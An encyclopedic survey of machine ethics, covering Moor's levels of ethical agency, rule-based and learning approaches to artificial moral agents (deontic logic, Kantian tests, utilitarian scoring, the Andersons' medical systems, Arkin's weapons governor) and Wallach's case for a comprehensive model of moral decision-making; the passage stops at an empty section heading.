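# Machine ethics and the case for a comprehensive model of moral decision-making in robots

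## What does it mean for a robot to make a moral decision?

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines a procedure for making moral decisions. It is sometimes called machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. The field is part philosophy and part engineering, and its subject is the artificial moral agent (AMA), a robot or program that weighs moral considerations and acts on the result without a person directing it at that moment.

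Computers that are nothing like moral agents already make choices that matter to people. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, describe how Colin Allen, a philosopher, drove from Texas to California without using one of his credit cards until he was near the Pacific coast. When he tried to buy fuel with it, the pump rejected the card because the company's computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious. Allen phoned the company, and a human agent listened to his story and removed the flag. The three admit that a tank of fuel matters little morally, but ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied someone they love a life-saving operation. Allen (2010), in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most machines then making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account, which machine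 ethics tries to provide.

Most writing on the ethics of robots is about people. The philosopher Asaro lists three things that "ethics in robotics" might mean: the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. Asaro wants researchers to address all three together, but machine ethics proper covers only the first. Anderson and Anderson draw the same line in the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*. For example, whether a robot should break off an errand to help a stranger is a question about the robot's own procedure, while the decision to leave a grandmother in a robot's care belongs to her family. Allen and colleagues raise a version of the errand question and ask whether the owner should be able to change how the robot is set to respond.

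In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen describe a moral decision as choosing an action when constraints, principles, values and social norms largely determine which actions are acceptable. Often the information is incomplete or false, the results are hard to predict, and the values conflict. Their definition includes quick, habitual responses that reflect a value as well as choices people agonise over, which makes the field much wider than the runaway trolley puzzles that usually introduce it.

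### Moor's four levels

To judge how much a machine must do before a moral decision is in some sense its own, most writers start from a scale that the philosopher James Moor devised. His 2009 article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with the *ethical impact agent*, any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time.

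An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's example is a cash machine, which pays out the right amount, checks that the funds are there and often limits daily withdrawals. It behaves as an honest clerk would, though nothing in its program represents honesty.

An *explicit ethical agent* can identify the ethical information in many kinds of situation, work out what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between its principles. In 2009 Moor still thought a sophisticated one futuristic. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe a crude one that engineers could probably already build. It is a self-driving car that, when it can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with the fewest, because it is programmed on the principle that maximising total happiness is the right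 thing to do. They call this judgement simplistic and treat whether anyone should build the car as a separate question.

The top category is the *full ethical agent*, which also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts and aims that are about something). Moor gives a normal adult human as an example, and no everyday machine qualifies.

The most important step for machine ethics is from implicit to explicit ethical agents. Moor describes it as the difference between acting *according to* ethics and acting *from* ethics. Formosa and Ryan explain it with a classic chess program, which represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good move. An explicit ethical agent does something similar with an ethical situation and a set of rules, norms or virtues. A kettle with a circuit-breaker may be safe, but it does not do this. Formosa and Ryan concede that there are marginal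 cases, and one of their own examples seems to be one. They count a neural network as potentially explicit if it has learned from ethical data and can adjust to new situations, but such a network may contain nothing that an inspector could identify as a rule.

Moor recommends the explicit agent as the field's target because it is advanced enough to be interesting but not so advanced that it might never exist. Formosa and Ryan accordingly reserve the term AMA for explicit and full agents. By their definition, an AMA takes in information from its surroundings, makes ethical judgements on its own, and acts on them in complex and new situations without human input at the time. An AMA may still be narrow, like a weapon that can apply the rules of war but can't advise a doctor on when to break a patient's confidence.

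Other definitions set different requirements. Allen uses *operational morality* for machines whose designers have foreseen the situations and chosen the right responses themselves, and *functional morality* for machines that can to some extent detect what is ethically relevant and choose accordingly. Allen doesn't treat these as sharp categories. The philosopher Sullins is stricter, counting a robot as a moral agent only if it is significantly independent of its programmers and operators, if people can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and if it behaves in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to others. Sullins concludes that a robot which meets all these conditions has rights and responsibilities. That conclusion doesn't extend to the pedestrian-counting car, so two people who disagree about whether "moral agents" exist may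 be using different definitions.

### Rules, learning, or both

An explicit agent needs some ethics to be explicit about. Moral philosophy offers three main families of theory, and the computer scientist James Gips went through them early on to see what each would demand of a robot. For a consequence-based theory, the best action is the one that leads to the best situation. A robot would therefore need a way to describe the world, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict the result of each, and a way to score the results. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, writes the score in the general form

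Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or other good that person *i* would get, and wᵢ is the weight that the robot gives to that person. Utilitarianism, the best-known theory of this family, weights everyone equally. An egoist's weights are 1 for himself and 0 for everybody else, and a designer who worried about fairness could give more weight to people who are badly off.

In duty-based (deontological) theories, whether an act is right depends on the act itself, so breaking a promise is wrong even when it would do some good, though many versions let a more important duty override a lesser one. Virtue ethics is about what sort of character to have, and Aristotle thought people acquire moral virtues through practice and habit. Gips noticed that this suits neural networks, which also develop through training and learn little from abstract theory.

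Builders of AMAs classify their methods differently, as top-down or bottom-up. In a *top-down approach*, the programmer chooses a moral theory or a set of rules in advance and designs the system to follow it. The program might calculate the expected utility of each option or check whether everyone could follow the same principle without contradiction. In a *bottom-up approach*, the machine acquires moral behaviour through learning, development or simulated evolution. Engineers might train a network on people's judgements of right and wrong, much as they would train one to recognise cats.

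Wallach and colleagues note that a bottom-up designer may also start from an ethical theory, but uses it only to say what the system should achieve and leaves open how. Utilitarianism can therefore be used in both approaches. A program that adds up everyone's happiness before each action is top-down, while one that learned its habits by trial and error, with rewards from a utilitarian trainer, is bottom-up.

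Each method has strengths the other lacks. Top-down rules make moral commitments explicit and, as Allen points out, people can use them to explain a decision afterwards. But no agent has time to compute all the consequences of an action, so agents also need dispositions to react acceptably on the spot. Allen proposes a *hybrid approach*, in which an agent acts on learned reactions and uses principles to evaluate them, often later, so that its next reaction is better. Formosa and Ryan cite two early attempts. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots uses the rules of war as constraints and has a module that can tighten them based on results. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson started from a list of duties and had their system learn from experts' judgements.

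### How the field began

The term "machine ethics" goes back at least to 1987, when the science writer Mitchell Waldrop used it in *A Question of Responsibility*, an article in *AI Magazine*. Waldrop (1987) started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think about those values openly. He thought a program might hold ethical concepts in a hierarchy of goals. The hard part would be defining those concepts precisely, and he expected people to learn something about themselves in the attempt, since a computer knows nothing about human beings and they would have to explain everything to it.

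Gips took up the question at a workshop in Florida in 1991. He had very little to build on and knew of only one actual computer system, which two other speakers presented at the same meeting. The next landmark was "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent," published in 2000 by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. It came about partly by chance. A prominent AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically, and Allen had just been invited to write for an AI journal. Allen worked on animal minds rather than ethics, and he brought in Varner, a colleague who was an ethicist. Allen's first approach was to ask whether a computer could compute the theories of Kant or Bentham.

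In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics for philosophers and computer scientists to clarify what the new field was. The contents list includes papers on a utilitarian mobile robot, Asimov's laws, and top-down and bottom-up methods (AAAI, 2005). The organisers rejected a paper by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. His *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* argued that every contribution on implementation used logic, apart from one on neural networks, and that nobody had considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Hibbard had an obvious grievance, but his criticism seems stronger now than it probably did then.

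In 2009, Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* brought the top-down, bottom-up and hybrid vocabulary to a wider public. Allen describes the book as addressing the practical question of how engineers could make the machines they were already building morally better.

### What would count as success?

That practical question is one of several reasons for building an AMA, and authors tend to present these reasons without clearly separating them. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach gives three within a few pages: robots that act on their own need moral faculties to be safe, computers can be used to test theories of ethics, and people will learn how they make moral decisions by trying to build a machine that does. These aims are compatible, but a machine can succeed at one and fail at another.

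If the aim is safety, ethics looks like an extra set of constraints on a program. Allen and colleagues explain that an engineer could make these constraints specific ("Obey posted speed limits") or abstract ("Never cause harm to a human being"), and could make them absolute or allow some stretching in pursuit of other goals. The result would be a "bounded morality", which works as long as the robot meets only the kinds of situation that its designers predicted. Success then depends on how much harm the robot avoids in a particular job. Moor suggests that a robot which distributes aid after a hurricane could lack much of human common sense and still do well enough. Wallach worries about situations that nobody predicted, so he wants robots that can evaluate their options explicitly. He argues elsewhere that this will require a comprehensive model of moral decision-making.

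Failure is less of a problem for a philosopher who wants to test a theory. Gips quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that a person doesn't really understand something until he can teach it to a computer, and observes that ethical systems which fill whole books often turn out to be too vague to program. On this view, a builder learns something even when the program gets stuck. Allen and colleagues go further and ask how an ethical theory can be enough to guide human beings if nobody can turn it into a working program. That objection seems too quick, because people apply utilitarianism with rough guesses about a few likely consequences, and a program could do the same. A failed program may also show only that the programmer chose a poor method. Still, the exercise seems to help some of those who try it. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson report in Philosophy Now's *Machine Morality*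 (2009) that their attempts to build ethical machines advanced their understanding of ethics.

The standard changes again when the machine is a model of human moral thought. Wallach and colleagues work with LIDA, Stan Franklin's computer model of human cognition, which they want to fit the findings of psychology and neuroscience. They say that such an agent may fall short of ethical ideals. That could make it a better model of people, but it would count against using the agent in a hospital.

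An early proposal for measuring success has the same tension. In the original Turing Test, a judge converses with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a *Moral Turing Test*, in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by an AMA, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. They saw that resemblance to humans might be too low a standard, because a machine that behaved noticeably better than people would be easy to spot and would also fail. Moor prefers to ask the robot to justify its decisions and to compare its reasons with those of good human decision-makers, because people so often disagree about the right answer. That avoids the problem with the Turing-style test, though a robot could give excellent reasons and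 still act badly.

### Is "machine ethics" one idea?

Machine ethics has so many definitions and aims that some philosophers have asked whether the name refers to anything in particular. Moor (2006) noted in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* that it is hard to say whether machine ethics exists without agreement on what counts as machine ethics. The field's boundaries have since widened, and Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, includes the problems of keeping AI under human control and aligning its goals with human values.

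Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that machine ethics is a consistent notion. In weak versions, a machine can count as "having an ethics" without reflecting on anything or, in some cases, even acting, which nobody would normally accept. Strong versions require a real moral agent, and there may have been no such machines when Müller wrote. He also suspects that some of the enthusiasm for machine ethics comes from wrongly inferring that machines need an ethics of their own because they act in ways that matter ethically. The collapse of a bridge also matters ethically, but nobody concludes from this that bridges need ethical principles.

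Moor's explicit agent is the natural candidate for a middle position between the weak and strong versions, but it is still partly open to Müller's objection. The pedestrian-counting car has a moral principle in its program but never reflects on it, so Müller could fairly ask why anyone would say that the car has an ethics. Allen and colleagues would probably concede the point about the word. They want artificial agents to act *as if* they were moral agents, and they put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. Acting as if is enough for an engineer who wants to reduce harm, or for a philosopher who wants to see whether a theory can be implemented as a program. It is harder to accept for those who want to model human moral thought, because people reflect on their principles. Wallach and colleagues themselves say that humans periodically re-evaluate the criteria they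 use to make decisions, and that a computational model of moral decision-making has to account for this.

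## Can a robot work from a fixed set of moral rules?

The most direct way to build an explicit ethical agent is top-down, and the main argument for this approach is about trust. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) describe two ways to establish that software deserves trust. Engineers can test it on many cases, or they can prove in advance that it will behave as intended. A thousand successful tests don't guarantee that the next will succeed, and Bringsjord and his colleagues think a robot with the power to end a patient's life needs a proof. Written rules supply the definite premises that a proof requires.

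People can also use rules to explain a decision, as Allen pointed out. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson add that a principle can cover cases its programmers never listed. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) repeats the more philosophical argument that a machine commits a fallacy if it learns only from what people do or approve of, because it infers what ought to be from what is.

These seem like good reasons to want rules, but they don't show that anyone can write rules that give a robot acceptable answers. Attempts so far have stalled on several different problems.

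### The Three Laws in "Runaround"

The most famous rules for robots come from Asimov's (1942) short story *Runaround*, which sets out three laws in order of priority. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

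The story takes place on Mercury, where the engineers Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. They later find him running in circles around the selenium pool and behaving as if drunk. The two men work out that there is something dangerous near the pool and that the laws are acting on Speedy like opposing forces. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls him forward only weakly. Speedy was an expensive model, so his makers had strengthened the Third Law, which pushes him back harder the closer he gets to the danger. If *s* is the strength of the order and *t*(*d*) is the strength of self-preservation at distance *d* from the danger, Speedy stops advancing where *t*(*d*) = *s*. The points where this holds form a ring around the pool, so he follows the ring.

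Speedy doesn't respond to new orders, and when the engineers alter the danger, he circles it at a new distance. Powell finally risks his life by walking out into the lethal heat. Speedy comes to save him because the First Law outranks the other two.

As worded, the laws shouldn't deadlock here. The Second Law outranks the Third, so a robot that followed the text would have walked into the danger, perhaps losing itself and the selenium over a casual order. Speedy gets stuck because his makers turned a strict ranking into strengths that vary with the circumstances. They sensibly wanted to avoid losing an expensive machine on a trivial errand. But this leaves the designer with an awkward choice between a strict ranking, which produces absurd sacrifices, and adjustable strengths, which can cancel each other out.

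The wording of the First Law is also a problem. A surgeon's cut injures the patient in one sense, and the clause about inaction could require a robot to try to prevent every preventable harm in the city. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch what the law would look like in formal logic. For every robot *x*, human *y* and state of affairs *p*, if *p* is injurious to *y*, then *x* ought to see to it that *p* does not happen. This is precise only because it leaves the whole difficulty to the definition of "injurious", which somebody still has to supply. In 2006 they could also say that machines were unable to work directly with natural language. Language models now can, but they still have to interpret the word "harm".

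### Proving that an action is permissible

Bringsjord and colleagues propose that robots should perform only actions that a program can prove ethically permissible. The proofs use deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation and permission to ordinary logic. Human overseers choose an ethical code, and the method doesn't require a particular one. Engineers translate the code into formulas and add general truths about time, events and actions, as well as specific facts about the workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. If the program can't settle a case, the robot stops and consults people.

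Their example has two robots on night duty in an intensive care unit. The first looks after a patient on life support, and the second looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. Each robot could do something terrible. The first could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and the second could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The overseers have four candidate codes:

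- a harsh utilitarian code, under which the first robot ought to end life support;
- an extension of it, under which the second robot also ought to delay the drug;
- a common-sense code, under which the second robot ought not to delay the drug;
- an extension of that one, under which the first robot also ought to keep its patient alive.

For each code, the program tries to prove that following it leads to the best outcome, in which one patient is alive and the other is out of pain. It finds a proof only for the last code. The common-sense code without its extension fails because nothing in it protects the patient on life support. An engineer could easily overlook a gap like that in a longer code, so the check is useful. But it doesn't show that the chosen code is morally right, because the overseers had already decided which outcome was best. The proof also assumes that the robots carry out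 their most stringent obligations.

Bringsjord and colleagues are frank about where the method runs into trouble. One problem comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Suppose the following are all true:

1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If Jones doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
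4. Jones doesn't perform it.

This situation is ordinary and has probably happened in real hospitals. But in standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while the last two imply that he ought not to. An axiom of the logic rules out opposite obligations, so the result is a contradiction.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A robot that acts only when it can prove an action is permissible would therefore lose its safeguard as soon as somebody nearby failed in a duty, because it could use the resulting contradiction to prove that every action is permissible. Some logics can handle this kind of case, and the three were trying to mechanise them.

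### Kant's test as a program

Programmers might instead give the robot a test and let it derive the rules. Under Immanuel Kant's best-known test, people should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is a personal principle of the form "I will do this action for this purpose." The test doesn't include a list of forbidden acts, so it seems like something a machine could compute.

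Powers, in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three versions of a Kantian machine. The machine could check a maxim for logical consistency. It could use commonsense reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Or it could treat ethical deliberation like revising a set of beliefs, so that a new maxim has to fit with those it already holds. In an earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Powers warned that a bare consistency test, as in the first version, might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. In the third version, the machine oddly keeps whichever of two conflicting maxims it accepted first, and the Andersons ask what reason there could be for this apart from the order in which the maxims arrived.

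Olson's 2026 logic gets further by testing whether an action would still work if everyone with the same purpose acted in the same way. The test assumes that an agent wills such a world and also acts on the maxim in it, then checks for a contradiction.

In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers making Jan a false promise to repay a loan. The logic requires three facts about the world: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, nobody believes promises to repay, and Karli's promise can't get her the money. But in acting on her maxim, she assumes the promise can get her the money. She is committed to the promise both working and not working. Under the logic, the maxim is therefore impermissible.

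The same method rules out murdering a rival for a job, because another person who wants the job would murder Karli. It also rules out gaining more leisure by never helping anyone, because Karli has to be alive to want anything, and nobody stays alive without help at some point. The logic evaluates purposes as well as actions, so it can distinguish a murderer's use of a knife from a surgeon's. A plain rule against harm would forbid the surgery unless someone wrote in an exception.

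The proofs depend on the facts they assume, and the third assumption about promises is false, because people do make false promises and most of us still believe promises. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional breaches, and says that a better version will need ways to express "few" and "most" as well as "all" and "some". A more serious limitation is that the logic takes the maxim as given. If someone accurately describes Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, the logic might permit it. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement, which the test was supposed to make less necessary.

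The test also seems to rule out harmless plans. Suppose Karli goes to the shop at seven in the morning to avoid the queue. If everyone who wanted to avoid the queue came at seven, there would be a queue at seven, so her plan would stop working and fail the test. A human reader of Kant would look for a better description of what she is doing, but with Olson's logic, somebody else again has to supply that description.

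### Adding up welfare

Utilitarianism seems easier to program, because the calculation is simple. The Andersons' version takes each person whom an action affects and multiplies the intensity of that person's pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from 2 to −2, by how long it will last and how probable it is. Adding the results gives

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

and the machine picks the action with the highest total. The Andersons think a machine could do this at least as well as a person. It would make fewer slips in the arithmetic, it needn't favour its friends, and it could consider options that a person would overlook.

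A made-up case illustrates a common objection to the theory. A hospital robot can take an action that is certain to cause one patient ten days of severe suffering, but has a 90% chance of giving each of five other patients five mildly better days. The first patient contributes −2 × 10 × 1 = −20, and the others contribute 1 × 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 each, or 22.5 together. The total is +2.5, compared with zero for doing nothing, so the program makes the first patient suffer. The Andersons accept that the theory can violate people's rights in this way, and that it ignores what people deserve for their past actions.

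The numbers are also hard to obtain, since a robot can rarely know how intense somebody's displeasure will be. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends a less demanding version, in which a properly programmed agent may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, meaning to find an option that is good enough. This reduces the searching, but the robot still has to forecast how people will fare, and making one patient suffer for the sake of five might well count as good enough.

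### Scoring a patient's refusal

The Andersons prefer a theory with several duties. They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have *prima facie* duties, each of which binds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross's approach fits ordinary moral thinking well, but it has no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons wanted a machine to learn how to decide this from experts.

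In one medical dilemma, a health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Each option gets a score on each duty, from +2 when it fully satisfies the duty to −2 when it seriously violates it.

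Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicines, and will probably die without it. The Andersons don't count a decision as fully autonomous if it comes from an irrational fear. These scores are an illustration on their scale:

| | Respecting autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Accept the refusal | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Difference | −2 | +4 | +4 |

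To turn differences into a verdict, the Andersons used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The program began with the hypothesis that every action outranks every other. The Andersons then gave it four cases with the ethicists' answers as positive examples and the same four reversed as negative examples, and it narrowed the hypothesis until it fitted. The result was a set of minimum differences, under which the worker should challenge the refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

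With scores like those in the table, the rule reduces to three thresholds. The worker should try again if the difference on autonomy is at least −2 and either the difference on harm is at least 1 or the difference on doing good is at least 3. The frightened patient meets these conditions, so the worker should try again. If the same patient refused because of a settled religious conviction, the decision would be fully autonomous, and the autonomy scores would be −2 and +2. The difference would then be −4, so the worker should accept the refusal even though the patient may die. If the patient instead refused, out of fear, a drug that would only have made them slightly more comfortable, the difference on doing good would be 2 and the difference on harm 0, so the worker should also accept the refusal.

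The dilemma has only 18 possible cases on this scheme, and the learned rule matched the ethicists' answer in the 14 that weren't used to train the program. The Andersons consider this significant because, as far as they knew, nobody had stated the principle before, although it was implicit in the experts' judgements. They have a point, and a doctor could read the rule and argue with it. Still, 18 cases is very few, and the Andersons took the answers from a published discussion of similar cases and assumed that bioethicists agree with those answers.

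People also have to make many of the moral judgments before the rule applies, such as deciding that a patient's fear makes a refusal less than fully autonomous. In MedEthEx, the Andersons' advice program, the user answers questions about the case and the program converts the answers into scores. For EthEl, their medication reminder for elderly people, an overseer, probably a doctor, enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the drug should do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to be felt or the benefit lost. The scores change as time passes. EthEl issues a reminder when reminding outranks staying silent, and if the patient keeps refusing, it contacts the overseer once the potential harm or lost benefit is serious enough. This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves the overseer to judge how dangerous a missed dose is.

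### A governor for weapons

War may be a favourable case for fixed rules because it has written law. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with funding from the US Army. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the motors and weapons that would carry them out.

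The governor turns sensor data and mission information into short logical statements, such as that the robot has properly identified the target or that the target is near a medical facility. It compares these statements with two sets of constraints, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come mostly from the laws of war and stay in long-term memory, where changing them requires two-key permission. One prohibition applies when the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark. The obligations come from the rules of engagement for a particular mission.

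The governor first checks for prohibitions and blocks the shot if any applies. If none does, it looks for an obligation to fire, and blocks the shot if there isn't one. When both checks pass, a further routine compares weapons and firing positions and picks the combination that should neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. If the expected damage is too great for the military value of the target, the routine tries a less powerful weapon, and if none is acceptable, it reports failure. When the governor blocks a shot, it reports which constraint was responsible, so that the robot or a human commander can make another plan.

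Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the logic doesn't have to be deep because the rules are so explicit in many cases. That is plausible for a rule about landmarks, but proportionality is much less explicit, because the program needs a number for how much a target matters and the laws of war don't contain one. Arkin also thought the same framework could regulate service robots whose actions are risky but not lethal.

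The bigger weakness is the information the rules depend on. Arkin and his colleagues call it a major assumption that a robot will be able to tell combatants from civilians accurately, with a usable measure of its own uncertainty. The governor compares that measure with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the robot wrongly identifies a farmer as a combatant with high confidence, it can carry out every later step correctly and still kill him.

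### Reasons that can outweigh each other

A designer can try to make a robot ethical through reinforcement learning, by rewarding good results and penalising bad ones. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, points out that this tends to commit the designer to a consequence-based ethics, because the rewards and penalties depend on outcomes. Dargasz keeps reinforcement learning for practical skills and adds a separate module that reasons about obligations.

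The reasoning follows the philosopher John Horty, who treats a moral reason as a default rule. A default rule derives an obligation from a fact, but only provisionally, since another rule may defeat it. In Dargasz's example, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge where people wander about. People sometimes fall into the river and will drown unless the robot rescues them. If the robot bumps into someone on the bridge, it may knock them in. One default rule says that if a person is in the water, the robot is obliged to rescue them. Another says that if a person is on the bridge, the robot is obliged not to push anyone off.

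Usually the robot can meet both obligations. When it can't, a priority ordering determines which one takes precedence, and the other is set aside only for the moment. This is an advantage over standard deontic logic, in which two opposite obligations produce a contradiction. Dargasz also uses a different technique for each kind of duty. Shielding enforces the ban on pushing by blocking forbidden moves, while the robot learns to carry out rescues through training.

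The robot learns reasons from a "moral judge" rather than starting with a complete set. If it walks past a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue them, and the module adds the rule. The robot also learns from this feedback which reasons take priority. In a real product, the judge might be a group of people with a stake in how the robot behaves.

Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, including a larger one and some with random events. The agent learned the reasons from feedback on cases, and its behaviour conformed to the obligations it derived. The design also compared favourably with a popular alternative that builds moral value into the rewards, although the experiments revealed shortcomings in the implementation. The results are encouraging for the engineering but show less about moral learning, because the judge in the experiments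 was a rule-following program and the agent was recovering right answers that someone had already written down.

One of Dargasz's examples shows how much depends on the judge. A robot that has learned to put rescue first might push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Dargasz thinks this is arguably sound moral reasoning. Many people would strongly disagree, since the person on the bridge was safe until the robot arrived and would now be in the same danger as the person drowning. But a critic can find the priority that led to the push and ask for a different one, which would be much harder if that priority were only implicit in a reward function.

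Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, argues that a logic for legal duties should expose inconsistent rules rather than rank them, so that people can remove the conflict by adding explicit qualifications. The argument comes from Kant's philosophy of law, which requires enforceable laws to be consistent. This approach has some appeal for robots in public places, because people could know in advance what a robot may do to them. However, someone would have to find the conflicts before the robot encounters them.

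### The frame problem and cases nobody foresaw

All of these systems apply rules to a description of the situation, and somebody has to produce the description. The *frame problem* is the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. Suppose a robot has a rule against harming patients and is about to hand someone a pill. The time of the last dose matters, and so might an allergy, a second prescription from another doctor, or the fact that the patient has swapped beds. A person would ignore the colour of the curtains without thinking, because it almost certainly has no bearing on the decision. A program that checked every fact for relevance might never hand over the pill. Adding a rule to ignore irrelevant facts wouldn't help, because the program would still have to work out which facts were irrelevant.

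The frame problem is partly about computing speed, but it is also about which facts a robot should reason from. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the formulas for a robot in a particular workplace would number no more than about four million, and that programs could already reason over sets of that size quickly enough. Computers have become much faster since then, but the estimate only covers searching facts that someone has already written down. Olson's proofs run smoothly partly because each one starts from the two or three background facts it needs, and Arkin's governor can block a shot near a landmark because its designers thought of landmarks.

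The usual reply is to keep the robot's job narrow. A designer can list most of what matters for a robot that reminds people to take medication, and can have it call a person about anything else. The Andersons add that a machine's ethics can't be more complete than the ethical theory people have agreed on so far. They would rather have a consistent set of principles that people can update than wait for a complete one. This seems right for many jobs, and it keeps the main benefits of rules, since inspectors can read a short code and engineers can verify it. Bringsjord and colleagues set a similar limit, saying that engineers shouldn't build robots for life-or-death situations in a domain if nobody can state its governing principles in clear English.

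Calling a person works only if the robot can tell that it has left its domain. When the program can't find a proof either way, that failure is an obvious signal to stop. But it gets no such signal when it can complete a valid proof without a fact that would have changed the answer. For example, the robot with the pill may prove that the dose is permissible for the patient in bed four without detecting that a different patient is in that bed that night.

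The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers to many cases it hadn't seen. He still concluded that principles were necessary, because people seem to rely on them when they revise their moral views, for example to pick out the difference between two similar cases. He also argued that an agent that can't question its original instructions would need a designer who had made no moral or engineering mistakes. Guarini was writing about what a network learns from its training cases, but his argument applies at least as well to a list of rules that the robot can never change.

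## Why would a robot need a comprehensive model of moral decision-making?

With rule-based systems, people make many of the moral judgements before the program starts. Somebody has to decide that a patient's fear makes a refusal less than fully autonomous, or that Karli's plan counts as murder. Wendell Wallach, who worked at Yale University's bioethics centre, thinks that a robot acting on its own in complex situations will have to make many of these judgements itself. He concludes that its builders need a comprehensive model of moral decision-making, which would explain how reasoning, emotion, habit, imagination, learning and other mental processes work together to produce moral judgements.

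### Wallach's argument

Wallach made this case in several works between 2009 and 2011, some of them with Colin Allen and Stan Franklin. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Robots will meet morally significant situations that their designers didn't foresee, and will have to evaluate their options themselves.
2. When people handle such situations acceptably, they rely on many mental processes, often without noticing.
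3. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly stressed one of these processes at a time.
4. An engineer has to build every process that the robot needs and get them all to work together.
5. Therefore, builders of such robots need a comprehensive model of how people reach satisfactory moral judgements.

One of Wallach's examples shows how much understanding people take for granted when they face a moral dilemma. You are hiding in a cellar with your neighbours while enemy soldiers search outside, and the baby on your lap starts to cry. If the soldiers hear it, everyone will die. Wallach asks what you would want a robot nurse to do if it were holding the baby. To recognise the dilemma, the robot would have to connect the crying with the soldiers, understand what they intend, and realise that its usual ways of comforting a baby have failed. A person would grasp all this so quickly that they would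 notice only the terrible choice.

The complaint about studying one process at a time applies to several schools of thought. Many moral philosophers concentrate on reasoning, while followers of David Hume emphasise sentiments such as sympathy. Psychologists have stressed heuristics (quick rules of thumb), intuitions that come before any reasoning, or a "moral grammar" of inborn principles that people apply unconsciously. The complaint is a little unfair to psychology as it stood by 2010, because Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) had already described two systems that matter for judgements about harm in *Our multi-system moral psychology*. But they also said their account was incomplete, so even a theory with more than one mechanism left a lot for an engineer to fill in.

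To illustrate the engineer's problem, Wallach imagines asking different people what a moral robot needs. A philosopher would analyse what it takes to compute an ethical theory, and a developmental psychologist would want to educate the robot in stages. A lawyer would want it to interpret past cases, and a mother might care most that it was empathetic. A roboticist would ask which sensors and memory it needs, and how it will recognise a problem that requires deliberation. Each answer is sensible, but none is enough on its own to build a working robot. Wallach adds that roboticists have learned from experience that overlooking one small consideration can make a project fail or even do damage.

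### Hurried helpers and the footbridge

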